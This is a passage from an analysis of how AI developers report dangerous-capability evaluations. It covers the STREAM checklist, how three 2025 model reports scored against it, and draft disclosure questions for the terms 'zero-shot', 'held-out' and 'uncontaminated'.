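The questions on thresholds matter most for a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. STREAM's sample answer describes a hypothetical multiple-choice test on which science undergraduates score 60%. Before running the test, the developer registers with an outside body that a score below 60% would be strong evidence against expert-level laboratory skill. A higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill and would call for more tests. Because the threshold is on record, the developer can't quietly raise it after seeing the result.

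The last group includes questions that developers may find uncomfortable. In another sample answer, three of the eight core members of a safety team disagree with the official risk rating, and the report explains why they disagree and how the company resolved the dispute. A reader learns much more from such an answer than from the rating alone.

### Three model reports from before STREAM

Three of STREAM's creators applied it to reports that three developers had published between April and June 2025, before the checklist came out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* covers the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. Two people scored most tests independently, the whole team settled disagreements, and the companies could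 object before publication.

Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, eight more were only partly met, and seven were not met by any. These totals count the best answer to each question from any report, so they are higher than the results for any single test. The best-described test in the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least partly. The equivalent figures were 11 of 23 for Claude 4 and 5 of 19 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

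The developers could improve their reports just by copying one another. For the Virology Capabilities Test, Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals but left out the human scores, while the other two gave human scores without labelled confidence intervals. None of the three reports included a sample question, described elicitation in full, or stated what combination of results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic's report, for instance, gives results for a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers can't tell whether the model had to recall facts or plan the steps of an attack.

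The reports predate STREAM, so these results are only a baseline. Higher scores for later reports wouldn't be enough to show that STREAM helped, because the researchers' impression was that model reports had already been getting more detailed. A better check would compare the chemical and biological sections of later reports with the cybersecurity sections, which the first version of STREAM doesn't cover. If only the chemical and biological sections improved faster than before, STREAM would be a likely cause. People who didn't help design the checklist should do the scoring, preferably without knowing when each report came out.

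### What the checklists ask about the three terms

A developer could answer every question on these checklists and still leave readers unsure what "zero-shot", "held-out" or "uncontaminated" meant.

| Checklist | "Zero-shot" | "Held-out" | "Uncontaminated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | No question | How the researchers divided the data; how development and evaluation data differ | No question |
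| CLAIM | No question | How they divided the data, and whether they kept images, patients or hospitals apart | No question |
| NLP checklist | No question | Details of the splits; a validation score for each test score | No question |
| STREAM | The prompts, and any extra training for the test | The developer's part in creating the test | No question |

CLAIM has the best question about "held-out" because it covers the level at which the datasets are separate. But the medical checklists and the NLP checklist suit researchers who divide a dataset themselves and know what their model was trained on. They have no question about what web text a language model may have been trained on before the study began.

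STREAM is meant for language models, and its question about elicitation covers part of what "zero-shot" leaves unspecified. A full answer describes the prompts and any data used to fine-tune the model for the test. It does not have to mention whether the model practiced similar tasks during its ordinary training, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found can raise scores a great deal. The question about who created the test would have helped readers of the FrontierMath results, since it covers a developer's role in a benchmark made with a third party. One of STREAM's sample answers states that certain training data contained no test questions, but this refers to the model that graded the answers, not the model that took the test.

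### Draft questions, with an example

Three more questions would cover most of the gap. The "unknown" option comes from the disclosure form by Angulo and colleagues. The example answers describe an invented test of 400 laboratory questions.

| Term | Question for the developer | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | How many worked examples did the prompt contain? Did any stage of training include solved examples from this benchmark or of the same type of task? Did you use questions with known answers to choose the prompt? | "The prompt contained an instruction and no worked examples. We chose its wording on 40 practice questions that don't count toward the score. Post-training included about 12,000 multiple-choice biology questions with answers, none of them from this benchmark." |
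| Held-out | What did you keep apart (questions, sources or whole types of task), and from whom? How many versions of the model took the test, and what did you use the scores for? | "An outside company wrote the questions and has never published them. Our training staff have not seen them. Five versions of the model took the test through our own service, with storage switched off. We used the scores once, to choose between the last two versions." |
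| Uncontaminated | Which training data did you search, and what counted as a match? How many questions matched, and what is the score without them? What could the search have missed? If you can't answer, write "unknown" and explain why. | "We searched all our pre-training and post-training text for runs of 13 words that also appear in a question. Matches affected 20 of the 400 questions, mostly through quotations from published protocols. The model got 212 of 400 right (53.0%), and 197 of the 380 unmatched questions (51.8%). We did not search for reworded or translated questions." |

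The answers let a reader estimate some of the errors. The matched questions raised the score by 1.2 points. If the two versions were equally good, choosing the higher-scoring one could have added about 1.4 points on a test of this length. If the developer had decided in advance that a score below 60% would rule out a dangerous level of skill, correcting for these errors would not threaten that conclusion, because both made the model look more capable.

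The answer about "zero-shot" is more worrying because the model got no worked examples and the answer mentions no tools. Someone who made a serious effort might get it above 60%. A reader would know to look for a result with stronger elicitation, and to distrust the claim if the report had none.

These questions are a draft, and nobody has tested whether developers would answer them fully or whether two coders would score the answers the same way. Developers should have to answer a question whenever they describe a test using the term it covers, or an obvious substitute such as "unseen" or "clean". This would limit disagreement about which questions apply to a report.

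### Box-ticking

Critics of checklists have good evidence that people fill them in carelessly. Hundreds of NLP authors answered "yes" to every question, and when Blanco and colleagues compared CONSORT checklists with the published papers, they found at least one error in most of the checklists. A developer under pressure to release a model could paste the same paragraph into every report.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, STREAM asks about the expertise of the people who wrote the answer key, rather than whether a report describes how the developer made the test. McCaslin and colleagues accept that some failures will go unnoticed. Some details, such as a major limitation of the test, are necessary only where they apply, and an outsider often can't tell that a developer has left one out.

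The draft questions have the same weakness, but they make a careless or dishonest answer riskier. An employee, an auditor or a court could establish whether a statement such as "Matches affected 20 of the 400 questions" is true. California law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer there would have good reason to check such a figure before publishing it.

Specific questions can also become too rigid. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's innovation department (ISED), warns that strict standards may encourage gaming. If a checklist required a search for matching 13-word sequences, developers might stop looking for reworded questions, which such searches miss. The draft therefore asks what the developer did without prescribing a method.

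### Details that developers can't publish

Some facts about safety tests are dangerous to publish. ISED advises evaluators to withhold successful methods of attacking a model, test items that could end up in training data, and questions that contain instructions for weapons. It recommends giving the public enough information to understand the result, giving trusted bodies such as government institutes more, and giving the developer full details of any weaknesses.

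Answers to the draft questions would rarely help an attacker, since they contain counts and procedures but no test content. Security is a much better reason to withhold a sample question about a virus than to leave "held-out" undefined.

STREAM accepts an independent body's statement in place of sensitive details, but the reliability of that statement depends on how much access the body had. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. They add that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. An evaluator who spent three days with a model and never saw the training data could honestly report finding no sign of contamination, even if the model had been trained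 on the test questions.

Readers therefore need to know how the outside body reached its conclusion. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes that every audit report describe who the auditors were, what they examined and how, what resources they had, what protected the process from interference, and who reviewed the work. The body's statement also needs to be specific. If a government institute certifies that a test was "uncontaminated", readers have a more trustworthy source but still don't know what it checked. The institute could instead confirm that it had seen the search results, that the search covered all post-training data, and that 20 questions matched.

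Official guidance from ISED recommends that benchmark owners keep some questions private and compare a model's scores on the private and public questions to detect contamination. It says the private questions would also provide "at least one uncontaminated measurement", but it doesn't define "uncontaminated".

That claim is reasonable under a definition that covers only copied questions, but it may be wrong under a broader one. Spiesberger and colleagues ran an experiment with reworded versions of half the MuSR mysteries. An evaluator who compared the two halves would have found almost no gap and might have concluded that the test was clean. ISED recognises part of the danger. It warns that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, and it says that owners may need to withhold a large proportion of a test. An evaluator who follows this advice should still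 report exactly what the comparison can detect.
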